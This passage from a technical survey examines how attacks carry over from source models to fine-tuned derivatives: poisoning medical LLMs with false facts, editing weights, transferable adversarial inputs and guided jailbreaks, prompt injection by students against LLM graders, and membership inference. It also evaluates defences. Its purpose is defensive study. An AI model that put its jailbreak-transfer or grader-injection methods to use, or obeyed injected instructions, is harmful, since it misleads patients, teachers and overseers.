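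*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) describes a blinded clinical review of hundreds of passages that the models had written. Human reviewers, who didn't know which model had written each passage, judged whether it could cause harm.

The "4.8 percent" could be a relative rise or a rise in percentage points. Suppose 20% of a clean model's passages were harmful. A relative rise of 4.8% would bring this to about 21%, and a rise of 4.8 percentage points would bring it to 24.8%. Reviewers would have to read more than 9,000 passages from each model to show that the smaller rise wasn't chance, but only about 400 for the larger one. Since they read hundreds and found a significant effect, the figure is almost certainly in percentage points. It applies only to passages about vaccines, and amounts to about one extra harmful passage in every 21.

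The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on standard tests of general language and on medical exam questions. One exam, MedQA, has 1,273 questions. If ten of them concerned the targeted vaccines and the poisoning caused five more wrong answers, the score would fall by only 0.4 percentage points. Models this small probably also do little better than guessing on such exams, so their scores have little room to fall.

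Newer models show the same problem. Tian and Rizoiu trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model from 2026, on false statements about capital cities. On MMLU, a broad benchmark of 14,042 questions, the resulting model scored 0.31 points lower than a copy trained on true statements, a difference that could be due to chance. Both scored more than 4 points below the original model, so a hospital could not have identified the poisoned copy by looking for a drop in the score.

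Alber and colleagues also tried telling the model to follow evidence-based medicine, giving it relevant PubMed abstracts, and fine-tuning it on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None of these remedies significantly reduced harmful output. However, the test with abstracts used at most 30 prompts, so it could easily have missed a moderate improvement. The models also had not been trained to follow instructions, unlike most current assistants.

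### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Because benchmarks missed the poisoning, Alber and colleagues built a filter that checks what a model writes. It relies on a knowledge graph, a database of statements that each link two concepts, such as a drug and a disease it may treat. The filter's graph has 21,706 concepts and 416,302 statements, extracted from PubMed by computer.

GPT-4 first breaks a passage into short statements. For each statement, an encoder finds the closest matching concepts and relation in the graph, and the filter checks whether the graph contains that combination. For example, the closest match for "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" is that aspirin may treat this kind of stroke, which the graph does not contain. The filter would reject a positive statement that is missing from the graph, but it accepts this sentence because it is negative.

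The filter caught 91.9% of harmful passages (its recall), and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful (its precision). Together these give an F1 score of 85.7%. Precision depends heavily on how common harmful passages are, and they were very common in this test. If *h* is the share of harmful passages, the filter missed 0.081*h* and wrongly flagged

0.919*h* × (0.197 / 0.803) = 0.225*h*

The overall error rate was 21.9%, so 0.306*h* = 0.219 and *h* is about 71%. The filter therefore wrongly flagged about 16% of all passages. Only 29% of passages were harmless, so it flagged about 56% of them.

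The table applies these rates to 1,000 answers.

| Share of answers that are harmful | Harmful answers caught | Harmful answers missed | Harmless answers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71%, as in the test | 652 | 58 | 162 | 80% |
| 5% | 46 | 4 | 532 | 8% |
| 1% | 9 | 1 | 554 | 2% |

If 5% of answers were harmful, staff would have to review 578 flagged answers out of every 1,000 to find 46 harmful ones, and most would soon stop taking the flags seriously. The filter is more useful for clearing answers. Of the 422 it doesn't flag, only 4 are harmful, or about 1%, compared with 5% of all answers.

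Most errors seem to arise when the filter converts prose into statements. When Alber and colleagues gave it ready-made statements based on the graph, its F1 score was 99.3%. A newer LLM might extract statements better than GPT-4 did and so cause fewer false alarms.

### Edited weights

An attacker who has a finished model can change a chosen fact in it without any poisoned documents. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) did this to four open-weight models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. The attacker must then persuade others to download the altered copy.

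The method relies on a grid of weights that works roughly like a lookup table. When the model reads about insulin, the grid receives a list of numbers, *k*, that represents the subject, and returns another list, *v*, that represents what the model associates with it. The attacker replaces *v* with *v*<sub>adv</sub>, which represents a false association, for example that insulin treats low blood sugar. For any subject *k*′, the edited grid returns

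old output + *s*(*k*′) · (*v*<sub>adv</sub> − *v*)

The number *s*(*k*′) is 1 for insulin and close to 0 for subjects with very different representations, so most other knowledge hardly changes.

Han and colleagues changed about 1.1% of a model's weights in this way and tested 1,025 false biomedical facts. The models repeated the falsehoods when asked in different words and contexts. Their perplexity, a measure of how well they predict ordinary text, did not change. But the edits had some side effects. After an edit that presented aspirin as a cancer treatment, the model wrote about genes, cells and chemotherapy more often.

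The researchers also wrote a false statement for each of 1,048 questions from the US medical licensing exam. The edited Llama-3 model answered 36% of the questions differently from the original. That figure includes every changed answer, right or wrong, so it doesn't measure how many patients would get bad advice.

Han and colleagues argue that such edits would carry over to chatbots fine-tuned from the altered model. This is plausible, because fine-tuning on other subjects is unlikely to change the edited association, but their main experiments did not test it. One of the four models, Meditron-7B, was already a medical fine-tune of Llama 2 when they edited it.

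### Poisoned fine-tuning data

*Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* attacked BioGPT with both edited weights and poisoned examples, before and after researchers at the Mayo Clinic had fine-tuned it on 65,000 breast cancer notes. One poisoned model recommended mesna, a drug that protects the bladder during chemotherapy, for diarrhoea, when the correct answer was loperamide.

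The study calls inserted terms such as "mesna" trigger words, but in its examples these terms appear in the model's answer, and the question mentions only an ordinary symptom. A clinician would therefore get the false advice without typing anything unusual.

Models trained on poisoned examples gave more natural answers than models with edited weights. On a scale from 0 to 1, overlap with the reference answers was 0.69 and 0.73 for the two models trained on poisoned examples, and 0.25 and 0.31 for the two with edited weights. Han and colleagues concluded that editing works better, but they measured how reliably the falsehood appeared and whether other facts stayed intact. The clean BioGPT models had overlap scores of 0.85 and 1.00, so a hospital with its own reference answers might have noticed either attack.

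### False facts and the decisions built on them

A hospital may use an LLM's answers to make a decision, such as which patients to see first. Tian and Rizoiu tested how false facts affect decisions, using capital cities instead of drugs. They trained eight models on text that stated a false capital 1,000 times for each targeted country, and trained matching copies on the true capitals. Each model then answered seven questions about whether a country's capital was in a given group of four cities. A fixed rule used the answers to choose one of eight cities.

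| Model | Prefers the false capital when asked directly | Rule chooses the false capital (true → false training) | Rule chooses the true capital (true → false training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 84.2% → 78.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |

The models nearly always preferred the false capital when asked directly, but this preference seldom decided the outcome. Gemma's accuracy still fell by 26 points, far more than the 10-point rise in false capitals, because a mixture of true and false answers can make the rule select a third city.

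A model can also pass a direct test and still contribute to a wrong decision. At half the dose, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which false training changed a correct choice to the planted one.

Retraining a poisoned model on the correct facts may not fix the decisions that depend on them. After further training on the true capitals, poisoned copies of one model preferred the right answer in at least 96% of direct comparisons, but they led to the right choice in only 10.8% of games, no better than picking one of eight cities at random. Clean copies with the same extra training did so in 88.4% of games. In this experiment, the false statements had replaced the true ones in the training data. When the data contained both, the corrected copies led to the right choice in 82.7% of games. Web poisoning usually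 leaves the true text in place, so its effects are probably closer to the 82.7% result.

Tian and Rizoiu also trained Qwen3.5 on real Facebook posts that claimed police had arrested more than 180 arsonists during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had charged 24 people with lighting fires. In 15 of 36 answers, the model asserted that there had been arson arrests, but only 7 of those answers included the number from the posts. Similarly, a hospital that searched for one specific wrong dose could miss the same false advice with a different number.

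### From a web page to a hospital assistant

None of these studies followed a false drug statement from a web page to a hospital, but together they cover many of the steps in between. Someone could start by falsely claiming, in comments on many websites, that a rarely prescribed drug is safe in pregnancy.

The comments first have to get into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance of this by inserting text into saved copies of web pages and running them through a public data-cleaning process. They found comment sections on 3.4% of pages. Of the inserted comments, 71.9% survived the extraction of text from the page, and 5.5% of the pages carrying those comments passed the quality filters. Multiplying these rates gives about 13 successes for every 10,000 pages tried.

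At that rate, matching the 1 million tokens in the vaccine experiment would take about 15 million attempts. The comments averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens, so the attacker would need about 20,000 successful comments. With longer articles, the attacker would need fewer successes.

An attacker might not need to add more poisoned text as training data grows. Souly and colleagues found that planting a backdoor depended more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data, and Graf and colleagues' results suggest something similar for opinions. They trained models to favour one brand over another, including Pfizer over Moderna. About 260,000 poisoned tokens shifted a 65-million-parameter model by 9.5 percentage points, and about 284,000 shifted a 709-million-parameter model by 11.1 points, although the larger model had read 11 times as much text. A false drug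 fact might behave differently, because more clean text would also include more correct statements about the drug.

The evidence is most mixed on whether the falsehood survives adaptation. In Graf and colleagues' largest model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, a dose of 0.001% shifted preferences by 11.2 points, but clean instruction tuning reduced the shift to 2.3 points. By contrast, *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes an experiment in which behaviour planted through 0.1% of the pretraining data survived such tuning. In one of Tian and Rizoiu's experiments, further training that didn't mention the targeted countries increased the number of false answers from 121 to 146 out of 165.

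| Step | What researchers tested | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Web page to training data | Graf and colleagues simulated comments and one public filtering process | Success on live websites and against developers' private filters |
| Training data to source model | Alber and colleagues trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on false medical articles | The effect on much larger models |
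| Source model to adapted model | Three studies applied medical, instruction or unrelated training, with mixed results | Survival after fine-tuning on a hospital's own notes |
| Adapted model to decision | Tian and Rizoiu used a game about capital cities | The effect on clinicians and patients |

Clinicians might notice a false statement without realising that it was planted. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which 42% of emergency discharge summaries written by GPT-4 contained invented information. Newer models may do better, but a planted false statement about a drug would still look like an ordinary mistake.

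An attacker targeting a particular hospital also has faster options than poisoning web data and waiting for someone to train a model on it. For example, if the hospital's assistant retrieves documents, the attacker can hide instructions in one of them. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a clinical review from August 2026, describes this as often a more pressing risk than data poisoning.

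## Inputs built on the public model that also fool its derivatives

An attacker can exploit a source model without tampering with it. Every neural network handles some inputs wrongly, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can search on their own computer for adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered to cause such errors. If a hospital or school has built on the same model, some of these inputs may also fool its version, even if the attacker has never used that version.

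### Why the public model can be enough

In a hospital's classifier *g*(*f*(*x*)), the head *g* is private, but the encoder *f* is often public. An attacker who has *f* can alter an input and compute exactly how far its embedding moves. The attacker doesn't know how large a shift the hospital's head can withstand under Nern and colleagues' robustness condition, but can look for a shift that exceeds the limit for most heads a hospital might train.

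In the example with two-number embeddings, suppose the attacker finds a wording that moves an urgent note's embedding to (1.2, 0.3). One hospital's head, 2*a* − 2*b*, scores the note 1.8, and another's, 3*a* − *b*, scores it 3.3, so both label it routine. As with the planted string, fine-tuning may not move the embedding far enough to correct the mistake.

The attacker makes all the failed attempts on their own computer, so the hospital's logs contain no sign of the attack until a working input arrives, and limiting queries per user doesn't help. The attacker needs to know which source model the hospital used, but developers often publish this. For example, Nagar and colleagues named Qwen3-8B as the basis of their system for drafting hospital notes.

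### Attacks on image encoders

Much of the early evidence comes from images. In *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023), Zhou, Hu and colleagues looked for a single alteration that, applied to any image, would fool any classifier built on a given encoder. Their attacker had access to the encoder but not to its pretraining data, the classifier or the classifier's training data. They tried both a faint pattern over the whole image and a visible patch covering 3% of it.

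The tests covered encoders trained by 14 different methods and four classification tasks. The patch caused errors in over 90% of cases on average. The faint pattern's average error rate ranged from 61% to 88%, depending on the encoder. Any wrong answer counted as a success, which is easier to achieve than a particular wrong answer.

Both the faint pattern and the patch also made image search less accurate. With one encoder, a standard measure of accuracy in finding matching traffic signs fell from 94% to 43% with the pattern and to 12% with the patch. A law firm's search tool that also compares embeddings could have a similar weakness, but this experiment did not involve text.

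Fully fine-tuning the encoder did not stop either attack. Zhou, Hu and colleagues also tried adding noise to the images, deleting some of the model's weights, and training the encoder on altered images to make it resist them. This training made the faint pattern slightly less effective until the researchers strengthened the pattern. It had no effect on the patch.

In *As firm as their foundations*, Hu, Gu and colleagues used only CLIP's public image encoder to produce altered images that fooled more than 20 models built on it. Some of these models outlined or detected objects, while others wrote captions or answered questions about a picture.

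Later work found the same pattern in text. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) cites *LinkPrompt*, a 2024 study in which adversarial text built on pretrained encoders also fooled classifiers fine-tuned from them. This setup is the closest to that of a hospital or school that fine-tunes BERT.

### Jailbreaks that carry over to fine-tuned LLMs

Tan and colleagues studied jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a text-generating LLM to answer a request it was trained to refuse. Their attacker has the source model's weights but can't query the adapted model while preparing the attack.

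They fine-tuned eight safety-trained source models, each on five datasets: two of general instructions, two of programming and one of school mathematics. They then built prompts from 100 harmful requests and measured the share that worked on both the source and the fine-tuned model. Another LLM judged whether each answer was harmful.

| Source model | Plain prompts built on the fine-tuned model | Plain prompts built on the source | Guided prompts built on the source |
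|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 47.4% | 24.4% | 69.6% |
| Llama-2-13B | 29.6% | 9.4% | 62.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 34.8% | 12.4% | 75.8% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 43.8% | 17.2% | 89.0% |
| Qwen-7B | 48.4% | 17.8% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.0% | 30.0% | 86.2% |
| Gemma-7B | 65.0% | 24.4% | 67.2% |
| Baichuan2-7B | 70.2% | 39.6% | 85.6% |

Plain prompts built on the source model worked 22% of the time on average, less than half the rate for prompts built on the fine-tuned model itself. They did only slightly better than a method that needs no source model. Translating the requests into other languages worked 17% of the time.

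The guided method is much more worrying. It uses the source model's internal activations to favour prompts that are likely to still work after fine-tuning. The researchers learned what those activations look like by fine-tuning their own copies of the source model on other tasks, which an attacker could also do. On the Llama-2-7B family, adding this guidance to the same type of search raised the success rate from 24.4% to 56.6%. Switching to a different type of search raised it further, to 69.6%.

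For all eight source models, guided prompts beat plain prompts built with full access to the fine-tuned model. Full access can still help, since another method that had it did better than the guided prompts on four of the eight. Some source models also have derivatives that are easy to fool. An older method, adapted to use only the source model, reached 78.6% on DeepSeek-7B's derivatives.

The fine-tuned models still refused nearly all of the harmful requests when the researchers made them plainly, so although fine-tuning can erode safety training, this doesn't explain the results.

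The researchers argue that the source model's activations contain information about which prompts will transfer. A simple classifier that saw only those activations predicted transfer to an unseen derivative of Llama-2-7B with about 75% accuracy. This is weak evidence on its own, because plain prompts fail about three-quarters of the time. A classifier that always predicted failure would do equally well unless the test contained equal numbers of successes and failures, as it did for a related classifier. The gain from guidance is more convincing because it shows that the information is useful in an attack.

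The form of adaptation made little difference. On models fine-tuned with general instructions, guided prompts had an average success rate of 75% after full fine-tuning, 77% after LoRA and 74% to 76% after quantisation. Additional training on human preferences reduced this only to 67%. On two larger models with 70 billion parameters, adapted only with LoRA, the success rate was 52% to 64%.

None of these models used medical, legal or industrial data, and most of the fine-tuning was a single pass through at most 80,000 examples. A sector model trained for much longer might differ more from its source. All eight sources in the table date from 2023 or 2024, so the rates may not apply to newer models.

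### Telling an inherited weakness from a common one

An attack that works on an adapted model may exploit a weakness inherited from its source model, but it might also work on almost any model. To tell which, a tester can build the same kind of attack on an unrelated model and try both attacks on the adapted one. If the attack built on the source model works better, that is evidence that the adapted model inherited the weakness.

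Zhou, Hu and colleagues used six image encoders to build faint patterns and tried each pattern on classifiers built on all six. Averaging their figures gives a success rate of 70% when the pattern and classifier came from the same encoder, 64% when they came from different encoders trained on the same photographs, and 52% when the encoders were trained on different photographs. Most of the attack's success therefore didn't depend on having the right encoder, and changing encoders would have given a user little protection.

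Tan and colleagues found a similar pattern with guided jailbreaks. Prompts usually worked best on derivatives of the model used to build them, but many also worked more than 60% of the time on derivatives of other models. Prompts built on Qwen-7B even worked better on one derivative of DeepSeek-7B than on one derivative of Qwen-7B itself.

One of their comparisons is clearer evidence of inheritance. They list a method called GCG-Ensemble among those that use no knowledge of the source, but they built its prompts on Llama-2-7B and one other model, so the attacker did have the source for the Llama-2-7B family. The method scored 40.2% on that family, while the same prompts averaged 9% on the other seven. The prompts scored only 0.6% on derivatives of Llama-2-13B, a larger model from the same publisher, so sharing a brand name with the source was not enough for the attack to transfer well.

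When an attack fools a finished application, the source model is only one possible cause. An organisation can narrow down the cause by changing one component at a time and repeating the attack.

| Component changed | Components kept the same | Likely origin if the attack stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | Training data and prompt | The source model |
| Fine-tuning data | Source model and prompt | The fine-tuning |
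| Prompt around the user's text | The adapted model | The application's prompt design |

The test needs many inputs, because almost any change can break an individual adversarial input by accident. Two components may also share the blame.

### How students can fool automated graders

Automated short-answer grading marks a response of a few words or sentences by comparing it with a model answer or a rubric (a list of marking criteria). Essay grading scores a longer text on a scale. Earlier systems fine-tuned an encoder such as BERT on answers that teachers had marked. Many newer ones use an LLM without further training and put the question, the rubric and the student's answer into its prompt.

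*GradingAttack* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Filighera and colleagues that attacked automatic graders based on BERT and T5, both pretrained models from Google. Inserting adjectives and adverbs into wrong answers led the graders to mark them correct, and human graders seldom noticed the manipulation.

This weakness most likely comes from fine-tuning. If good answers in the training data tend to contain more descriptive words, a grader can learn to reward the words themselves. The attack also worked on two separately pretrained models, so a flaw specific to one of them is a less likely cause. This is only an inference. A proper test would train both models on several sets of marked answers and compare the results.

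### The essay suffix

Yamamura and Ganguli (2024), in *Fooling LLM graders into giving better grades*, used high-school essays that human experts had scored. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a rubric and an example essay for each possible score, then asked it to analyse each new essay before grading it.

The model's score was largely determined before it wrote the analysis. A simple formula applied to its internal activations at the end of the essay predicted the final score with a correlation of 0.8 to 0.9. The researchers then found short strings of words that strengthened the activations associated with top marks when added to the end of an essay. These suffixes raised scores on essay questions and grading prompts that were not used in the search.

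The best suffix also raised the scores given by Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and Google's Gemini 1.5, although it tended to work less well on larger models. It consistently helped essays that already scored fairly well, but sometimes lowered the marks of weak ones. The researchers did not test whether teachers would notice the suffix, but a teacher who read to the end of the essay probably would, because it is a jumble of words.

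The suffixes also worked on Qwen and Gemini, so the weakness isn't specific to Llama's weights. The researchers traced it to the models' chat templates. All three suffixes contained an ordinary word that many templates also use to label the user's text. When the researchers removed this word, the suffixes became much less effective on Gemini 1.5 Flash. They suggest that the word leads the model to treat the rest of the suffix as the user's opinion, not as part of the essay.

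To check this, they trained the pretrained version of Llama-3.1-8B on about two million conversations, then repeated the training with one change, replacing the ordinary word in the template with a special token that never appears in normal text. The suffixes raised scores far less in the model trained with the special token.

Because both versions started from the same pretrained weights, the weakness must have come largely from the chat training. A school normally adopts a model that has already had this training, so it inherits the weakness. Switching to another publisher's model may not help, because several publishers use similar templates.

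### Instructions hidden in answers

In *GradingAttack*, the attacker adds either an optimised string of tokens or a plainly worded instruction to play a role in which the answer is correct. The study tested seven open-weight models on one set of real science answers and four sets of mathematics problems, which 42 LLMs answered in place of students. The optimised strings produced the mark the attacker wanted 15% to 28% of the time, depending on the dataset, and the role-play instruction did so 38% to 49% of the time.

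The higher figures probably overstate what a student could do, because a student normally controls only the answer. In one test, the role-play instruction worked 49% of the time when placed at the very end of the grading prompt, 30% when placed directly after the student's answer, and 15% when placed directly before it.

In Qwen2.5-7B, instruction training seems to have introduced much of this weakness. The role-play instruction worked at most 8% of the time on the plain pretrained version, but 53% to 81% of the time on the Instruct version, which Alibaba had trained to follow instructions. However, the attack may fail on a plain pretrained model simply because the model is bad at following any instruction, including the request to grade.

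The study rates attacks partly on "camouflage", meaning that the grader's overall accuracy hardly changes. It did not ask teachers to look at the altered answers. A school that monitored only overall accuracy could miss the attack, but a teacher reading the answer would see an instruction unrelated to the question.

*Important You should give me full credits!* (Li, Filippov and colleagues, 2026) is the most realistic of these studies. In it, a student adds instructions for the grading model to an answer, a technique known as prompt injection. The student doesn't know the question, the rubric or the model in advance, and must reuse the same text for every answer. The researchers tested 30 questions, with 100 real student responses to each, on graders from five developers.

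On average across all attacks and graders, 56.9% of attempts raised the score. A simple hand-written instruction raised every score that Llama-3.1-8B gave, by an average of 40% to 83% of the full scale, depending on the question set. The average rise was 20% to 76% for Gemini 3 Flash and 12% to 43% for GPT-5-mini. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted this attack well, with average changes between −7% and +2%, but it gave higher scores to 20% to 72% of responses when the added text contained many fake examples of graded answers. These researchers also did not test whether teachers would notice the added text, but a long list of fake examples would be hard to miss.

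The same texts fooled models from unrelated developers, so this weakness is not inherited from a single source. The application puts the teacher's rubric and the student's answer into one prompt, and a model trained to follow instructions may also follow any in the student's answer. This prompt design makes the attack possible, and the choice of source model affects how often it succeeds.

### Defences for graders

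Li, Filippov and colleagues tested two defences that a school could add without retraining anything: a warning in the grading prompt, and PIGuard, a separate model that checks each answer for prompt injection before it reaches the grader. The table gives the share of attacked answers that still received a higher score.

| Grader | Hand-written instruction, with warning | Hand-written instruction, with PIGuard | Fake examples, with warning | Fake examples, with PIGuard |
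|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54% | 6% | 73% | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56% | 22% | 56% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3% | 1% | 40% | 16% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23% | 4% | 84% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95% | 7% | 73% | 18% |

The figures for PIGuard assume that the school gives each flagged answer the score it would have received without the added text. In practice, someone would have to remove that text first.

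PIGuard's published results for hand-written instructions imply that it catches 94% of attacks but also flags about 0.4% of ordinary answers. If 10 of 1,000 students cheat this way, it will flag about 9 of them and 4 honest students, so a flag should lead to a human check rather than an automatic zero. Another filter caught 96% of the hand-written instructions but only 3% of the answers with fake examples, which suggests that it had learned to recognise a familiar style of attack.

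The position of the warning may matter. In Qwen3-4B, a warning before the student's answer, telling the model to treat the answer as material to grade, reduced attention to the injected text by 55%. Warnings after the answer reduced it by 28% to 32%. Attention is only an indirect sign that a warning works.

Yamamura and Ganguli's change to the chat template deals with a cause of the problem, but it has to be made during chat training. A school using a finished model can't get the same benefit by editing the template file, because the model has already learned the old labels. The researchers tested the new template only against suffixes built for the old one, so an attacker who searched against the new template might find others that work.

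### A private version of the source model

Most existing defences did little against the guided jailbreaks of Tan and colleagues. On the Llama-2-7B family, a filter for unnatural text left the success rate at 69.6%. A reminder to behave safely reduced it to 64.8%, and the best of these defences, which modifies the model's internal activations, to 54.6%.

Their own defence, PGP-Guard, reduced it to 18.2%. On three other families, the rate fell from between 67% and 89% to between 23% and 31%. The adopting organisation secretly rearranges the source model's weights before fine-tuning, without changing any of its answers. For two successive layers with weights *W*₁ and *W*₂, and an added constant *b*₁ in the first, the new values are

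*W*₁′ = *PW*₁, *b*₁′ = *Pb*₁, *W*₂′ = *W*₂*P*ᵀ

The matrix *P* puts the first layer's outputs in a new order, and *P*ᵀ restores the old order as they enter the second layer. PGP-Guard also multiplies some weights by random numbers and divides matching weights by the same numbers, so these changes cancel too.

The rearranged model gives the same answers as the original, so it is just as vulnerable until fine-tuning begins. All the protection must come from fine-tuning changing the two models differently. Reordering alone shouldn't cause this, because each weight would receive the same update in its new position. The random scaling probably causes most of the difference, since it alters how much a given update changes the model's behaviour. Tan and colleagues saw no noticeable loss of performance on ordinary tasks. They say the rearrangement prevents fine-tuned models from inheriting the weakness,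 but they don't make clear how it changes fine-tuning.

An attacker can also try to imitate the defence by rearranging the public model at random and fine-tuning their own copy. When the researchers did this, the best of ten attempts succeeded 29.9% of the time, averaged over three source models. Each attempt took about 12 hours of processor time. Someone who stole the rearranged weights could do better by approximating the secret changes.

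The defence does not help a school that freezes its encoder and trains only a head, because every input, including an adversarial one, would still get the same embedding that the attacker computed from the public file.

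## Private records memorised by the source model

A source model can reveal information about people whose records were in its training data. Suppose a hospital group trains an encoder on its patients' notes and gives it to a small clinic, which fine-tunes it to sort referral letters. The clinic never receives the notes, but the model's weights depend on them, so someone who queries the clinic's classifier might learn about the hospital group's patients. The clinic's own training records and embeddings can also leak, but the clinic knows what those contain.

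### Three kinds of leakage

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and tries to find out whether it was in the training data. This can still be harmful. If everyone in the training data attended an HIV clinic, membership reveals a diagnosis that the record may not mention.

In extraction, the attacker gets the model to reproduce training text. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) point out in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* that this usually requires a long enough piece of the original text to use as a prompt and a way to check that the output is genuine.

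In attribute inference, the attacker knows a few facts about a person and uses the model to work out another, such as a diagnosis. The model can reveal that fact without repeating any of the person's notes. It can also predict it correctly from age and sex alone, so a fair test has to include similar people whose records were not in the training data.

### What adaptation can add or remove

Let *D* be the pretraining data, *S* the source model and *A* the adapted model. Fine-tuning produces *A* from *S*, some new data and some random choices. If the new data and the random choices are independent of *D*, then

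*I*(*D*; *A*) ≤ *I*(*D*; *S*)

Here *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much you can learn about one variable from another. This result, the data-processing inequality, means that adaptation can't add information about the pretraining data. An attacker who has *S* could fine-tune a copy on similar data and learn as much from that copy as from *A*.

The Oxfordshire classifier therefore can't reveal more about the Boston patients in MIMIC-III than ClinicalBERT does. Anyone can download ClinicalBERT, so an attacker interested in those patients would study that model rather than the classifier. Leakage through an adapted model matters most when the source model is private, as in the hospital group, because the adapted model may be the attacker's only way to reach the memorised records.

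The inequality holds even if adaptation removes nothing. A frozen encoder keeps all the information it had, although a head that outputs only two scores reveals little of it per query. The inequality also doesn't measure how hard the information is to extract. Training a model to follow instructions could make memorised text easier to obtain with a plain question, even if an expert with the source model could always have obtained it.

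### Detecting pretraining text in an adapted model's output

*Inside the Black Box* (Xin, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an attacker can tell from a fine-tuned model's output which texts its encoder was pretrained on. The researchers fine-tuned four public encoders (BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa and XLNet) for three kinds of task: classifying texts, labelling names of people and places, and answering questions about a passage. The attacker could see only the final output, such as five scores for a restaurant review. The researchers trained a small classifier on passages they knew to be in or out of the pretraining data, so that it could tell from this output whether a passage had been included.

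Half of the test passages were members, so random guessing would give a precision of 0.5. With BERT, the attack's precision was about 0.77 for text classification and 0.87 for the other two tasks, and it found a similar share of the members. Fine-tuning gave little protection. On restaurant reviews, the attack was right 83% of the time when the researchers trained only BERT's head and 82% when they trained every layer. The attack worked better when the adapted model had more output categories, which fits the idea that a head with few outputs limits the leak.

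These figures may not measure memorisation. The members came from Wikipedia and a collection of books, while the non-members came from other datasets, including film reviews. A sentiment classifier will give different scores to an encyclopaedia article and a film review, whether or not its encoder was trained on either. Repeating the attack on an encoder that was never trained on Wikipedia or the books would be a useful control, but Xin and colleagues don't report one.

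They tried to rule out style as an explanation by having GPT-3.5 paraphrase the member passages and using the paraphrases as non-members. Attack accuracy against BERT was then 56% to 61% on the three classification datasets, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, but 83% for both name labelling and question answering.

The paraphrase test only partly addresses the objection. In the published examples, nearly all the original passages are in lower case and some have no punctuation, while the paraphrases have normal capitals and punctuation. These differences could affect a model that labels names, since capitals and punctuation help show where a name begins and ends. Xin and colleagues report that the paraphrases resembled the originals more closely than other Wikipedia passages did, but any paraphrase would share more words and meaning with its original than those passages would.

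A further problem with the question-answering result is that its fine-tuning data also came from Wikipedia articles, so it wasn't independent of the pretraining data, and fine-tuning may have reinforced the model's memorisation of some articles. The study also used a separate collection of stories as non-members, with accuracy between 64% and 92%, but this could partly reflect differences in formatting between the collections. The 56% to 61% results are probably the best guide to how detectable BERT's memorisation of its pretraining text is, though even these could partly reflect formatting.

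### Fairer tests on fine-tuned models

In *TMI! Finetuned Models Leak Private Information from their Pretraining Data* (2023), Abascal, Wu and colleagues avoided the problem of style by drawing members and non-members from the same dataset. In most experiments, they pretrained 129 image classifiers, each on a random half of the images, so any given image was a member for about half of the models. They then fine-tuned the models for a new task. To attack one model, they compared its output with those of the other 128.

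One of their examples shows how a trace of a pretraining image can survive fine-tuning. Some of the models were pretrained on a particular picture of a dugong, a marine mammal. After fine-tuning, none of the models could output "dugong" because the new task had no such label. But when given the picture, the models pretrained on it had higher confidence in "elephant" and "platypus" than the others did, while confidence in "scissors" hardly differed between the two groups.

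The researchers measured success with AUC, the chance that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member. When they trained only a new head, AUC ranged from 0.68 to 0.91 across three tasks. It fell to 0.55, close to guessing, when they retrained every layer to recognise pet breeds, a task unlike the original one. In another test, they set the attack to wrongly flag 1% of non-members. It identified 41.5% of members when only the head had changed, and 20.6% when fine-tuning had updated 96% of the weights.

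These results are good evidence that pretraining data can leak through a fine-tuned model. But the attacker had to know the model's design and have enough similar data to train 128 imitation models. An outsider would struggle to do this for a private hospital encoder, though a former employee might manage it.

The evidence for text is weaker. Abascal and colleagues fine-tuned Transformer-XL, a public language model with 283 million parameters that was pretrained on a known set of Wikipedia articles. The attack's AUC was 0.67 after fine-tuning on one topic-classification dataset and 0.59 after fine-tuning on another. The researchers couldn't afford to pretrain their own language models, so they trained a single attack classifier on outputs from other fine-tuned copies of the same model. These outputs covered all the test passages and were labelled by whether each passage was in the pretraining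 data. The AUCs may therefore partly reflect memorised labels, which a real attacker wouldn't have. The image experiments don't have this flaw, because each image was in the pretraining data of some models but not others.

### When a patient is in both datasets

Fine-tuning with differential privacy gives a clinic little protection for people whose records the encoder has already memorised. In one of Abascal and colleagues' image tests, strict differential privacy during fine-tuning reduced the share of pretraining images that an attack identified from 16.1% to 10.7%, at a false alarm rate of 1%.

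Differential privacy can also fail to protect the clinic's own patients if their records were in the pretraining data too. Its guarantee puts a ceiling on any membership attack:

share of members caught ≤ *e*<sup>*ε*</sup> × false alarm rate + *δ*

Smaller values of *ε* and *δ* give stronger protection. With *ε* at 0.5, *δ* at 0.00001 and a false alarm rate of 0.1%, no attack should identify more than about 0.17% of members. For images in both datasets, the attack identified 2.5%, about 15 times that limit. The guarantee is mathematically correct but covers only the fine-tuning step. In a hospital group, where patients move between sites, many people could be in both datasets.

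### Why membership tests often fail on LLMs

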